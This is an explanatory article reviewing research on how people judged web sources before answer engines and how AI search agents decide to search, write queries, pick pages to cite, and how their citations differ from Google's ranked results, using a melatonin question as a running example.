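# How AI search agents choose sources, and how well people can judge the answers

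## How did people judge sources before AI wrote the answer?

An answer engine searches the web and writes an answer with citations. Perplexity is one, ChatGPT acts as one when it searches the web, and Google shows a similar AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above its search results for some queries. Before answer engines, people mostly used a ranked list, which is a results page of links in order, and chose which links to open. With either kind of search, users have to decide what to believe. Researchers studied that decision for decades before answer engines existed and found that people often made it badly, so any fair assessment of answer engines has to start from that finding.

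Suppose someone wants to know whether it is safe to take melatonin, a sleep supplement, every night. A ranked list of search results might include a page from a national health agency, another from a company that sells melatonin, a newspaper article and a forum thread. For each one, the user sees a title, an address and a line or two of text. The user has to guess which link is worth opening, then decide whether to believe the page and whether to open another. The user also has to notice if the agency and the seller disagree.

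An answer engine might respond to the same question with two sentences, saying that short-term use seems safe for most adults and that evidence on years of nightly use is limited, with links to the agency and the newspaper. By then the sources have been chosen and compared, often by a search agent, which is a language model that decides by itself when to search, what to search for, and which results to read and use. The user now has to judge whether the two sentences are right, whether the linked pages are good sources, and whether those pages state or clearly imply what the answer attributes to them, which is called citation support. A bad page can fully support a false claim, and a true sentence about melatonin can link to a page that never discusses long-term use.

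Source credibility is how reliable people think a site or author is, and researchers often measure it with expert ratings of web domains. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separates presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions (government agencies are probably careful), from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavioural choice, as did earlier research on how people work with machines. Someone can doubt the melatonin answer and still act on it because it is late and the bottle is on the table. Trust is calibrated when it is higher for correct, well-supported answers than for wrong or unsupported ones. A reader who trusts every answer to the same moderate degree does not have calibrated trust, even if that degree looks sensible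 on average.

### Source effects and shortcuts

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an early experiment in which Yale students read booklets of articles on four disputed topics, including whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription. Students read identical text attributed to different sources. The antihistamine article, for example, was attributed to either a medical journal, which 95% of the class had rated trustworthy, or a mass-circulation pictorial magazine, which 6% had. Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Scores on a factual quiz barely differed (84.0% and 81.5% correct).

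Four weeks later the gap had closed. The net change in agreement had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to about 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the main analysis rests on only 61 students and the distrusted source did slightly better on one topic, the future of cinemas. Still, the pattern suggests that knowing the source protects readers mainly while they are reading.

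Those students did not choose what they read, whereas people searching the web must first decide which pages to open. Rieh (2002) observed 15 scholars searching and found that they made two kinds of judgment. They made predictive judgments when they guessed from the results page how useful a link would be, and evaluative judgments once they had opened the page. In the melatonin case, the user makes both kinds of judgment with the ranked list, but the answer engine automates most of the predictive ones.

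Both kinds take time and thought. The communication researchers Metzger and Flanagin, whose work Biswas and Lin summarise, showed why users fall back on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, when evaluating a source properly would take too much effort. Recognising a name or noticing a professional layout is much quicker than assessing a medical argument. These shortcuts can be sensible, since a health agency's name is a decent guide to whether its melatonin page is sound. But some cues are easy to fake, and others, such as position in a list of results, reflect something besides reliability.

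### Did people trust the top result?

The best-known experiment on the position of search results is "In Google We Trust", which Pan and colleagues published in 2007. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski describe the experiment and repeat it in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. College students did ten search tasks while a device tracked their eyes. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw all the results on the page in reverse order. Students strongly favoured links near the top, even when those links didn't help with the task. Pan and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's positioning more than their own judgment.

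*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), by an overlapping team, reports click counts from a study of 22 students with the same three conditions. The sessions are quite possibly the same too, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. Separate judges rated how relevant each result looked. In the swapped condition, they preferred the second link on 36 results pages. Students clicked only the top link on 10 of those pages and only the second link on 7. Where the judges preferred the top link, students clicked only that link on 15 pages and only the second link on 1. The paper calls this tendency to favor the top link "trust bias". But when the researchers reversed the list, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, so students did notice that something was wrong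 with the ranking.

The effect looked weaker in Schultheiß and colleagues' 2016 replication with 25 German students. Position still affected where people looked, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked. Even when the results were shown in reverse order, about half of first clicks went to Google's original top result, which was now last. But many of the participants were studying library and information management, and they rated each result's relevance just after choosing among the results, which may have made their choices look better than they were. The study is reasonable evidence that people can resist the influence of position, but weaker evidence that ordinary users had learned to do so.

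The kind of question probably matters too. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) reports that in informational tasks, where the user wants a fact rather than a particular website, people tried the top results even when these seemed less relevant. The melatonin question is an informational task.

All of this evidence is about which results people click, not whether they believe them. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023), in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, argue that later researchers have widely misread Pan and colleagues. In their view, the students trusted Google to put the most relevant results first, which is not the same as believing what the top page says. They showed 3,196 people mock results pages for questions about Covid-19, shuffled the order of the accurate results, and asked each person to click one result and then rate how trustworthy one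 or more results were. Each step down the list cut the odds of a click by about 16%, but trust ratings did not change with rank.

Participants also told good results from bad ones fairly well. They rated misinformation 1.56 points lower than accurate results on a five-point scale, and only 2.6% of those who saw a false result clicked it. These figures may overstate how well people calibrate their trust, because the false results were blatant (one type called Covid a hoax) and the participants were younger, more liberal and more favourable to vaccines than the general population. A page that is subtly wrong about melatonin would be a harder test. In one experiment, a banner warning that the reputation of the sources was unknown made calibration worse. It lowered trust in accurate results by 0.23 points but didn't change trust in misinformation, perhaps because that was already near the bottom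 of the scale.

Not every study has found that users separate rank from credibility. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) cites a 2010 study by Hargittai and colleagues, who watched more than a hundred college students search while thinking aloud and found that they took a higher place in Google's results as a sign of a more reliable site. Both findings could be right, because someone asked to rate a single highlighted result will look at its text and source, but the same person searching alone may never consider whether a result is credible. In an economic study of click rates, Glick and Seabright concluded that rank works partly by controlling attention, but mainly because users rely on the search engine's reputation instead of the individual website's. Overall, people in the rank experiments seem to have relied on the engine's reputation when deciding what to open, and at least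 some of them judged the content separately afterwards.

### Lateral reading

Wineburg and McGrew watched 45 people evaluate live websites: 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group of a few hundred that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task used minimumwage.com, which presents itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs both the site and the institute.

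| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for judging the splinter group's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Mean time before leaving that site's opening page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds (two never left) | 100 seconds (nine never left) |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 40% |

Every fact checker judged the Academy the more reliable source on bullying. Historians often equivocated, and 60% of the students chose the splinter group. The historians and students mostly read vertically, which means they stayed on the site and studied its logo, layout and tone. The fact checkers read laterally, which means they took a quick look at the page, then opened new browser tabs and searched for what others said about the organisation. In the terms above, the fact checkers looked for reputed credibility, while the others relied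 on presumed credibility.

Historians evaluate documents for a living, yet seven of the ten took the presence of a reference list under the splinter group's article as a mark in its favour. One said that the references "all seem like perfectly credible sources" and concluded that the site could be trusted. A few of the references were links to news blogs and an online dictionary.

Lateral reading also takes skill with search results, because a high rank can mislead people even while they are checking a source. One historian investigating minimumwage.com typed the name with a stray space and got a page of results from the organisation under investigation. A fact checker looking into the same group skipped the first four results and opened the fifth, an entry in a directory of front groups. Stanford News (2017) reports that the researchers call this habit "click restraint", and that some of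 the historians and students who left the page clicked high-ranked links indiscriminately.

The study is small, and the researchers chose sites that hide who is behind them, so its failure rates don't apply to everyday searches, where many of the sites people open are what they appear to be. Still, the results make it hard to argue that educated readers with a ranked list were dependable judges of sources.

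### What changes when the page arrives inside an answer

Readers can use lateral reading to find out who is behind a page and whether to believe them. When search engines returned a ranked list, this was most of what users needed to know, because they could see the alternatives and read the chosen page themselves. The search engine had already selected pages by ranking them and briefly described each one in a snippet, but users could inspect both the ranking and the snippets on their way to the content.

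A reader of a cited answer has to judge the source, the system's choice of that source, and the system's account of it, each of which can fail separately. The health agency may be an excellent source on melatonin, but the system may have picked its page for travellers with jet lag over its page on long-term use, or turned "we do not know" into "no known risks". Looking up the agency would reveal neither mistake. The reader would have to run the search again to catch the poor choice and open the page to catch the distortion, but users rarely open cited pages.

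Biswas and Lin note that the same assistant may generate a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence, and that a link lets readers inspect the page but doesn't establish that the page supports the claim. Readers can still use the old shortcuts to judge the source, since they can recognise a good name in a citation as easily as in a list of links. But recognising the name doesn't help them tell whether the system passed over a better page, or whether the cited page contains the claim about melatonin in any form.

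## How does an AI system get from a question to a few cited pages?

When someone asks a chatbot the melatonin question, the system first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes one or more queries, gets results, perhaps searches again, writes an answer and attaches links to a few of the pages. The user often sees very little of what happens between the question and the answer.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these steps. The researchers recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested their chat histories under European data protection law and donated 171,264 conversations. Besides the prompts and answers, the histories often contain the search queries, the pages returned and the links in the answer. ChatGPT users supplied 84% of the conversations, and the analysis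 mainly covers those in English.

People use these chatbots for different things, which makes the histories hard to compare. So the researchers also sent 1,000 opening prompts from the ChatGPT histories to a model from each company through its API, the interface that software developers use. This comparison is fairer, but a model can behave differently through an API than in the company's own chatbot.

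### Deciding whether to search

Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14.0% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58.4%, Grok-4.3 on 76.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 82.5%. One model might answer the melatonin question from model memory (what it learned in training), while another looks it up. These rates are not typical of everyday use, because the researchers chose half of the prompts from those on which ChatGPT had originally searched. Across all the donated histories, the chatbots searched in about 3% to 6% of exchanges, although the share was rising on all four platforms.

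Companies give their models instructions about when to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and other things that may have changed, and answers questions about established facts directly. The melatonin question could fall into either category. Unofficial copies of OpenAI's instructions suggest that its guidance differs considerably between models. The instructions for GPT-5.3-chat list many reasons to search, including medical questions, but also many cases in which the model should not search. The instructions for o4-mini, an older model, tell it to "err on the side of over-browsing".

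Amani and colleagues tested how much such instructions matter by swapping them between models. o4-mini searched on 478 of the prompts with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, down from 634, and GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 with o4-mini's instructions, up from 140. The instructions had some effect, but most of the difference between these two models remained after the swap.

To test whether searching improves answers, the researchers took the prompts on which each model chose to search and generated a second answer with search turned off. A language model then scored both answers for factuality from 1 to 5. Searching raised the average score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek. For Claude, which searched most often, the average fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29, though the answers became more complete.

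Answers scored higher still, between 3.85 and 4.42, on prompts where the models did not search. The researchers conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need the web. That may be right, but those prompts may also have been easier, and the experiment never required the models to search on them. The scores are also unreliable. In a check on 30 answers, the judge came within one point of the human raters' median factuality score only 67% of the time. The three human raters agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance (a weighted kappa of 0.005, where 0 is chance level).

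The user can usually tell from the links that a search took place, and ChatGPT users can request a search by selecting Search. If the melatonin answer has no links, though, the user can't tell whether answering from the model's memory was justified.

### Writing the queries

A model rarely searches for the user's exact words. The melatonin question might become "melatonin nightly use long-term safety adults". Nearly 80% of the donated prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Those queries are still long compared with the two to four words people typically type into a search engine.

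The query can also include details the user did not type this time. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may add a rough location and details from its saved memories before it sends a query to an outside search provider. For example, if a user has mentioned being vegan, ChatGPT may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan ones. In the donated conversations, about 80% of the terms in first queries could have come from the conversation history and 30% from the latest prompt, with some overlap. Someone who mentioned a pregnancy ten messages ago might therefore get different sources on melatonin from someone who didn't, without knowing why.

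The platforms also differ in how much they search and how many of the results they cite:

| Averages in real use | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per prompt | 3.1 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Results per query | 14.1 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Results per answer | 28.4 | 16.6 | 40.7 | 14.4 |
| Links cited per answer | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Share of results cited | 13.3% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 34.1% |

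All of these figures are for answers that involved a search. The first two rows cover only the cases where the history recorded the queries, which were fewer than half of ChatGPT's. In those cases ChatGPT received an average of 43.2 results per prompt, compared with 28.4 overall.

In the donated histories, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time and could use each set of results to write the next query. Through the APIs, only GPT-5.3-chat sent several at once, which suggests that the pattern depends at least partly on the software and instructions around a model.

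Developers can usually see the queries. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, the record of a search "usually (but not always)" includes them. Chatbot users can request their own data, as the donors did, but DeepSeek's exports don't include the wording of its queries.

### Getting results and searching again

Each platform uses its own search system, and these systems return noticeably different pages. In real use, ten domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's search results and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were especially common on both platforms and also ranked highly on DeepSeek. DeepSeek also received many results from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site that was not prominent on the other platforms.

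Programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow were the most common in Claude's results. Amani and colleagues report that Reddit and YouTube were absent from those results, but their appendix describes both as prominent on all four platforms, so they were probably just much less common on Claude. Claude's users may ask more about programming, but that can't fully explain the differences between platforms, which also appeared when every model got the same prompts. Even then, the models wrote their own search queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the search systems.

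Neither the user nor an outside researcher can find out why the search returned a particular melatonin page. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks results using "multiple factors" meant to help people find relevant, reliable information. Search engines also keep their ranking formulas secret, but users of a ranked list can at least see the order. The next section covers how far the sites that AI answers cite differ from Google's results.

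After reading the first results, a search agent may search again. In the donated conversations, later queries tended to be more specific, adding a date, a place or a name. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this stage on a much larger scale, using 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym between June and December 2025. DeepResearchGym is a service built for research that searches fixed snapshots of the web, so the agents using it may not behave like consumer chatbots.

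Nearly half of the sessions consisted of a single query. In the longer ones, a language model labelled each step from one query to the next. Agents switched to another aspect of the topic in 37% of steps, repeated a query almost unchanged in 32%, narrowed it in 22% and broadened it in 9%. In sessions that sought facts, the share of near-repeats had reached 43% by the ninth step. Near-repeats returned mostly the same pages (78% overlap on average), while switching to another aspect returned almost entirely new ones (7% overlap). *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents alternated between major rewrites and queries they had already sent.

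An agent that starts with a poor melatonin query may therefore run several more searches similar to the first. These repeats could be a form of checking and may not harm the answer, but the logs don't record whether the answers were right.

Do agents learn from the pages they retrieve? Ning and colleagues approached this by taking the words that were new in each query and calculating the share that had appeared in any earlier result in the session:

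share traced = (new words found in earlier results) ÷ (all new words)

Suppose an agent goes from "melatonin long-term safety" to "melatonin heart failure cohort". If earlier results contained "heart" and "failure" but not "cohort", then two thirds of the new query words had appeared in those results. The average share was 54%, and it rose to 78% when the agent was narrowing its query. This fits with agents picking up leads from what they read, but doesn't prove it, because a long page contains many common words and the logs don't record what the agent paid attention to. In the donated conversations, search results contributed only marginally to the wording of later queries on ChatGPT and Claude, but more on Grok. The two studies measured different systems in different ways, so it is still unclear how much agents learn as they go.

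### Choosing which pages to cite

The system now has perhaps 15 to 40 retrieved sources and will show the user a handful. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, a paper from Aiso Boost, a company that monitors AI citations, writes the chance that a page ends up in the answer as a product:

P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited, given exposed)

"Exposed" here means that the page reached the stage where the model could cite it. If a health agency's melatonin page is exposed in half of all runs and cited in a fifth of those, it appears in 10% of answers. A page that is exposed in only a tenth of runs but cited every time also appears in 10%. Someone who sees only the finished answers can't tell whether a good source is missing because the search never found it or because the model passed over it.

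In real use, platforms cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of their search results. When the researchers replayed prompts through the APIs, Grok's share rose to 25.5% and Claude's rose from 19.9% to 39.7%. The models, prompts and interfaces all differed, so the cause is uncertain, but the figures are clearly not fixed traits of a company's models. Settings may matter. According to *Citations*, xAI's guide for developers who use Grok, links in the text are on by default in one version of the interface and off in another. Even when they are on, whether and where they appear depends on the model.

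Cited pages tended to come from more popular domains than the retrieved pages did, as measured by the Tranco ranking. Amani and colleagues call these domains more authoritative, but a popular site can still be a poor source on melatonin.

About 5% of the links that ChatGPT and Claude cited were not in the recorded search results. The researchers attribute these to model memory, though an incomplete record could also explain them. Links that led nowhere were rare. About 2% of ChatGPT's cited links went to a missing page with no archived copy. The researchers count these as probably invented, but nearly all of them came from the search results, so at least some may have been real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them.

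### Tracing the claims back to pages

A model's answer can mix information from the pages it retrieved with information from its training. To separate the two, Amani and colleagues split answers into atomic claims, or single factual statements. A model judge then looked for support for each claim, first in the citation directly after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

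The citation next to a claim was the most common source of support (30% to 46% of claims, depending on the platform and setting). Other citations in the same answer supported another substantial share. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages the answer did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the researchers could find.

In the melatonin answer, the sentence about short-term safety might carry a link to the newspaper when the statement actually appears on an uncited agency page. A reader who opened the newspaper article would find nothing to back the sentence up, even though a good source for it was among the results. (Later sections cover the audits of how often cited pages support the claims next to them.)

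These shares don't establish for certain where a claim came from. If an uncited page contains the claim, the model may have taken it from there or produced it from memory. The researchers suggest that claims without any supporting page probably came from model memory, but a claim would also fall into this group if its source page had changed since the conversation or if the judge had misread a passage. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 93% of test examples, but there were only 30 examples, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other just 78% of the time.

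Claims with no supporting page also looked less accurate. On ChatGPT, the average factuality score was 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported, 3.35 for those that another citation supported, 3.33 for those that only an uncited page supported, and 2.84 for those that no page supported. The difference between the first and last groups was larger on Grok (4.40 against 3.40) and smaller on DeepSeek (4.17 against 3.92). Claude's figures were too uncertain to conclude much from.

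Part of this gap may come from the method, because the judge that scored ChatGPT's claims could search the web, which probably made claims that are easy to find online easier to confirm. The scores are also not a fair ranking of chatbots, because the researchers varied the judges by platform to avoid sending one company's conversations to another. Still, ChatGPT's claims from uncited pages scored about as well as many of its cited ones, so the main problem with them may be that readers cannot check them.

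### Why the citations are not a list of what the system read

Most retrieved pages never appear in the answer, as the numbers above show. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured this gap by subtracting the pages an answer cited from the pages the model visited. They counted a page as visited if the model's search log listed it. They used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, collected on LMArena, a site where two models answer the same question.

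| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Estimated uncited pages, typical question | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

GPT-4o's log lists few pages that the model didn't cite, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the log, mostly to the pages the model cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from the log, and in limited testing OpenAI's chat interface showed far more page visits. If they are right, the log is weak evidence that GPT-4o cites almost everything it reads.

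The exact figures are out of date, since OpenAI shut down its older GPT-4o search models in July 2026. The answers also came through APIs, so they may not match what users of Google's own products saw. A more lasting result is that, when pairs of models answered the same question, a model added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra page in its log. Perplexity's models covered that whole range, so the size of the gap between pages logged and pages cited depends heavily on how a company sets up its system.

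Strauss and colleagues call the gap "exploitation" because publishers get no credit for pages that the systems use. A count of pages can't support that claim by itself. They assume that every page in the log was relevant, whereas xAI notes that Grok may examine a page and leave it out because it isn't relevant enough, as a human writer would. The claim-by-claim results from Amani and colleagues are stronger evidence of missing credit, because the uncited page in their study at least contained something that the answer said.

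OpenAI offers developers a "sources" field that lists every URL the model consulted, which is often more than the answer cites. xAI gives developers a similar list. ChatGPT users can sometimes open a Sources panel that shows the cited pages and "other relevant links", but OpenAI doesn't describe it as complete.

Even a complete list of addresses would not show what the model read. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page or search for a phrase within it, and developers can limit how much text from the results reaches the model. Newer versions of Claude can write code that filters search results before it reads them, so the model may never see most of a page in the results. Anthropic gives developers each page's address and title but encrypts the text of the results, apart from up to 150 characters of any passage that Claude cites. A developer checking the melatonin answer could read the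 agency's full page but could not confirm which parts Claude had seen.

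## Which sites do AI answers cite, and how far do they differ from ranked results?

The links in an AI answer don't include everything the system read, but they are the part users see, and researchers can compare them with Google's results for the same question. Most comparisons have found little overlap. In one large study from December 2025, AI Overviews and the ordinary results below them had roughly nine links each and shared about three on average. But Google's and Bing's ranked results also overlap little, so low overlap alone doesn't show that AI has made search unusually different. Comparing which kinds of site appear more or less often is more useful, though studies only partly agree on this.

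### How researchers measure overlap

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the links that two lists share by all the different links in the two lists together:

Jaccard similarity = (links in both lists) ÷ (different links across the two lists)

Suppose Google lists nine pages for the melatonin question, an answer engine cites nine, and three pages appear in both. The two lists contain 9 + 9 − 3 = 15 different pages, so the score is 3/15, or 0.20. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. They can look lower than readers expect, since the score here is 0.20 even though the lists share a third of their pages.

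The overlap between AI citations and ranked results can look quite different depending on how it is measured. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compares AI Overviews with Google's top five results on medical questions. The AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in the top five. Across all the questions, the two sets contained 31,688 different pairs of question and page, of which 6,412 appeared in both, giving a Jaccard score of 0.20. The Jaccard score is lower because it also counts the pages that only the AI Overviews cited, and the AI Overviews cited about 64% more pages than the researchers took from Google.

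Jaccard scores therefore fall when one list is much longer than the other. Researchers sometimes avoid this by dividing the number of shared links by the length of the shorter list. Tannenbaum did so for four AI engines and got an average of 0.021, so unequal numbers of citations don't explain why those engines cite such different pages. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) applies the same check to the web and app versions of four Chinese systems, counting sites instead of pages. DeepSeek and Doubao scored between 0.73 and 0.79, but Tencent Yuanbao scored 0.53 and Qwen 0.43, so two versions of one product can cite substantially different sites.

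The measured overlap also depends on whether a study compares pages or whole domains. If Google lists a health agency's page on long-term melatonin use and the answer cites the same agency's page on jet lag, they count as a match only when the study compares domains.

Jaccard similarity ignores order, which is a drawback when people mostly open the top few links. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account. It calculates the share of links that two lists have in common in the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on, then averages those shares, giving the most weight to the earliest. Scores again run from 0 to 1, but two lists with the same links in a different order score below 1.

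### Google's results, AI Overviews and Gemini

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they sent 11,500 queries to Google and recorded the first page of ordinary results, along with the AI Overview if there was one. They also sent the queries to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its API, with web search turned on. Real users' searches made up 5,000 of the queries, and the rest covered shopping, local services, debates, simple facts and complex explanations.

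AI Overviews appeared on 51.5% of the real searches, 94.6% of the requests for complex explanations and only 17.4% of the keyword searches for products. They were most common for longer, informational queries phrased as questions, like the melatonin query. The comparison of sources covers the 7,439 queries for which all three systems returned links.

The average Jaccard similarity, counting pages, was 0.18 between AI Overviews and Google's results, 0.16 between Gemini and Google's results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each system returned about nine links on average, so list length has little to do with these scores. The two AI products had the least in common, which is odd because Google makes both and builds AI Overviews on a lightweight Gemini model. A shared AI preference for certain pages therefore doesn't explain why both differ from the ranked results.

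### Is that an unusually large difference?

Search results change from one moment to the next, so some of the difference could be random. To check, Grossman and colleagues sent each of 100 sampled queries twice at the same time, from the same type of device and the same place. The rank-biased overlap between the two runs was 0.86 for Google's results, 0.69 for AI Overviews and 0.52 for Gemini. Google's results had an overlap of only 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.21 with Gemini, so random variation explains only part of the difference.

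As a second control, the researchers compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's for the same 100 queries. The rank-biased overlap was 0.14, lower than for either AI product. (The 0.18 above is a Jaccard score, so it isn't comparable.) Someone who switched from Google to Bing would have seen at least as large a change in sources as someone who used the links in the AI Overview instead of the results below it. The exact gap is uncertain because the Bing figure comes from far fewer queries than the figures for the AI products. But when the researchers repeated the main comparison on desktop computers instead of phones, the overlap between AI Overviews and Google's results rose to 0.31, which makes the gap look larger.

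This result undercuts the idea that AI search departs unusually far from Google's ranking. When dozens of pages could answer a query, as is probably true for melatonin, any two systems that rank the web in their own way will pick different ones. Low overlap also doesn't mean that one list is worse. Grossman and colleagues respond that Bing's small market share made its differences less important, whereas Google puts AI Overviews above the results for a large share of all searches. They have a fair point that the change affects many people, but that doesn't make the change itself larger.

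The control on repeated queries also showed that AI citations are less stable than ranked results. The researchers made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark. The overlap between the sources for the original and edited queries was 0.74 for Google's results, 0.49 for AI Overviews and 0.50 for Gemini. Gemini's overlap was barely higher when the query was repeated unchanged, because its sources varied so much anyway. The wording of the answers tended to change along with the sources. Two people who ask about melatonin in almost the same words may therefore get different evidence and a somewhat different answer.

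The links in AI Overviews also change more over time than Google's search links. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran the same queries about two months apart. The overlap between the two runs was 45% for Google's links and 18% for those in AI Overviews. They also asked five AI systems 209 yes-or-no questions twice, five minutes apart. With randomness set to its minimum where the system allowed it, between 9% and 27% of the answers switched between yes, no and mixed. For example, one AI Overview said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later another said that it does. Answers to ordinary questions probably switch less often, because the researchers chose questions for which a model's answer was uncertain.

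Google's top ten results all pointed the same way for only 16% of such questions. A ranked list therefore gives users a chance to see the disagreement, while an answer engine usually gives them one side, and perhaps the other if they ask again.

### Which kinds of site gain and lose?

In Grossman and colleagues' data, the 1,000 most popular websites supplied 37.8% of the links in Google's results, 36.5% of those in AI Overviews and 27.9% of those in Gemini. The share for AI Overviews was close to that for Google's results across all links, but well below it for the first link. A top-1,000 site supplied the first link for 52.7% of queries in Google's results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

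For the same query, both AI products were less likely than the ranked list to include popular sites and those of government and educational institutions, and more likely to include sites that Google owns. AI Overviews favoured google.com and YouTube, and Gemini favoured YouTube to a lesser extent. The study can't establish whether Google intends this or whether, for instance, videos suit the way its models retrieve evidence.

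Medical questions follow a similar pattern. According to *Does the Citation Matter?*, government health services and academic health systems were more common in Google's ordinary results, while commercial health publishers were more common in AI Overviews. So for melatonin, the national agency's page probably has a slightly better chance of appearing in the list than in the answer above it. (Whether the cited sites are less credible overall is the subject of the next section.)

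Answer engines cite fewer government sites than Google returns, but they still cite them often. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of several answer engines, reports that government sites received 33.0% of the citations that went to the 25 most-cited domains. Wikipedia received 15.2%, and social media sites, including Reddit and YouTube, received 8.8%. These shares exclude the many less-cited sites and depend on what the researchers asked, but they make it hard to argue that answer engines neglect official sources altogether.

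The finding about popular sites also weakens when Bing is included. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected results from six AI systems, Google and Bing for 55,936 queries, most of them based on trending topics from July and August 2025. They used a web browser instead of APIs, so their data should be closer to what users saw. The sites' median Tranco rank, where 1 is the most popular, was 713 for ChatGPT, 746 for Google, 1,362 for Perplexity, 1,809 for Google's AI Mode, 2,412 for Bing, 2,507 for Grok, 3,805 for Gemini and 3,912 for Copilot.

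Zhang and colleagues conclude that every AI system except ChatGPT tends to cite less popular sites than conventional search engines do. That is true compared with Google, but Bing's typical site was less popular than those of ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Mode. The difference may therefore arise because Google's results include unusually many popular sites.

Whether AI answers cite less popular sites than Google can depend on how a study measures popularity. In Kirsten and colleagues' data, a version of GPT-4o that decided when to search cited a smaller share of sites from the top million than Google did (81% against 89%). But among the cited sites in the top million, GPT-4o's median site was more popular than Google's (rank 1,124 against 2,352).

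### Publishers that block Google's AI crawler

Some of the differences come from publishers' decisions. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, although each appeared in both Google's results and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries. They include the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and ScienceDirect. Facebook, Yelp and Tripadvisor were also missing. All of these sites block Google-Extended, which Google describes as the crawler for sites to block if they don't want Gemini to train on or cite their content.

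Gemini's failure to cite *Nature* on melatonin would therefore not show how Gemini rates the journal. Blocking probably also partly explains why popular sites make up a low share of Gemini's citations, since many of the sites that block it are very popular.

Google says that blocking Google-Extended has no effect on a site's place in the ranked results or on whether AI Overviews can use it. Yet AI Overviews were less likely than the ranked list to cite sites that block Google-Extended. Grossman and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that publishers may want to rethink blocking, but the evidence is too weak for that advice. The comparison accounted for a site's popularity and category, but sites that block AI crawlers may have other things in common, such as paywalls, that make AI Overviews less likely to cite them. A better test would follow the same sites before and after they started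 or stopped blocking.

### Sources from beyond the first page

People rarely look past the first page of results, so an answer engine could help by finding good pages further down. Kirsten and colleagues checked how far down the cited sources ranked, using 4,706 queries about politics, science, products and general topics. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

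AI answers may cite different sites from the ranked results partly because the systems usually rewrite the question before they search. When a study compares the cited sites with the ranked results for the user's exact words, the difference could come from the rewritten query, the system's choice of results, or both. None of the overlap studies separates the two.

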